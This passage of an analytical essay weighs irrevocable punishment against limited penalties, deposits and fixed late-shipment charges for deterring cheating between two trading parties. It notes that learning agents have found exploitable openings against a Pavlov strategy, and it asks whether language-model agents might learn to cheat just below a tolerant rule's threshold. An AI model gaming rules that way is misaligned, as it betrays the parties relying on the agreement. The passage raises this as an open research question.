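Learning agents can find such openings without instruction, as those that Mahadew and Shock tested did against Pavlov.

Delay weakens deterrence in another way, because an attacker may get what it wants and leave before the punishment begins. An irrevocable threat seems to avoid these problems, since the target can't wait for the other side to relent.

But a punishment can deter without being irrevocable. A cheat must expect to lose more from the punishment than it gains by cheating, given the chance that it escapes punishment. If B cheats for four weeks while A ships as usual, B gains 8 points over honest trade. If neither side then shipped for five weeks, B would lose 10 points, and trade could resume afterwards. This works only if B wants the relationship to continue. If B might disappear, A could ask a neutral party to hold a deposit of more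 than 8 points and release it only after both sides had presented their evidence.

A can also discourage disguised cheating without judging B's intent. The firms could agree on a fixed charge for every late shipment, whatever the cause. Cheating gains B 2 points in a week, so a charge of slightly more than 2 points would remove the profit if A notices nearly every default. An honest B would pay the charge in about 10% of weeks, but A would receive the money, so the firms together would lose nothing. If A's feed had wrongly shown a delay, A could refund the charge.

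A small charge gives little protection against an attack that would destroy A or leave it unable to respond. The case for an automatic, irrevocable response, such as Perimeter's, is strongest for these attacks, but a false alarm about one would also do the most damage. Such attacks are also so rare that nobody could collect thousands of realistic trials.

Neither side has shown how these arguments apply to language-model agents. The case for limited punishment rests mainly on simple games and on experiments with people. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents that know about a tolerant rule learn to cheat just below its threshold. Supporters of irrevocable punishment have not shown that it deters these agents better than a smaller, reliable penalty, or that any extra deterrence would outweigh the harm from false alarms.
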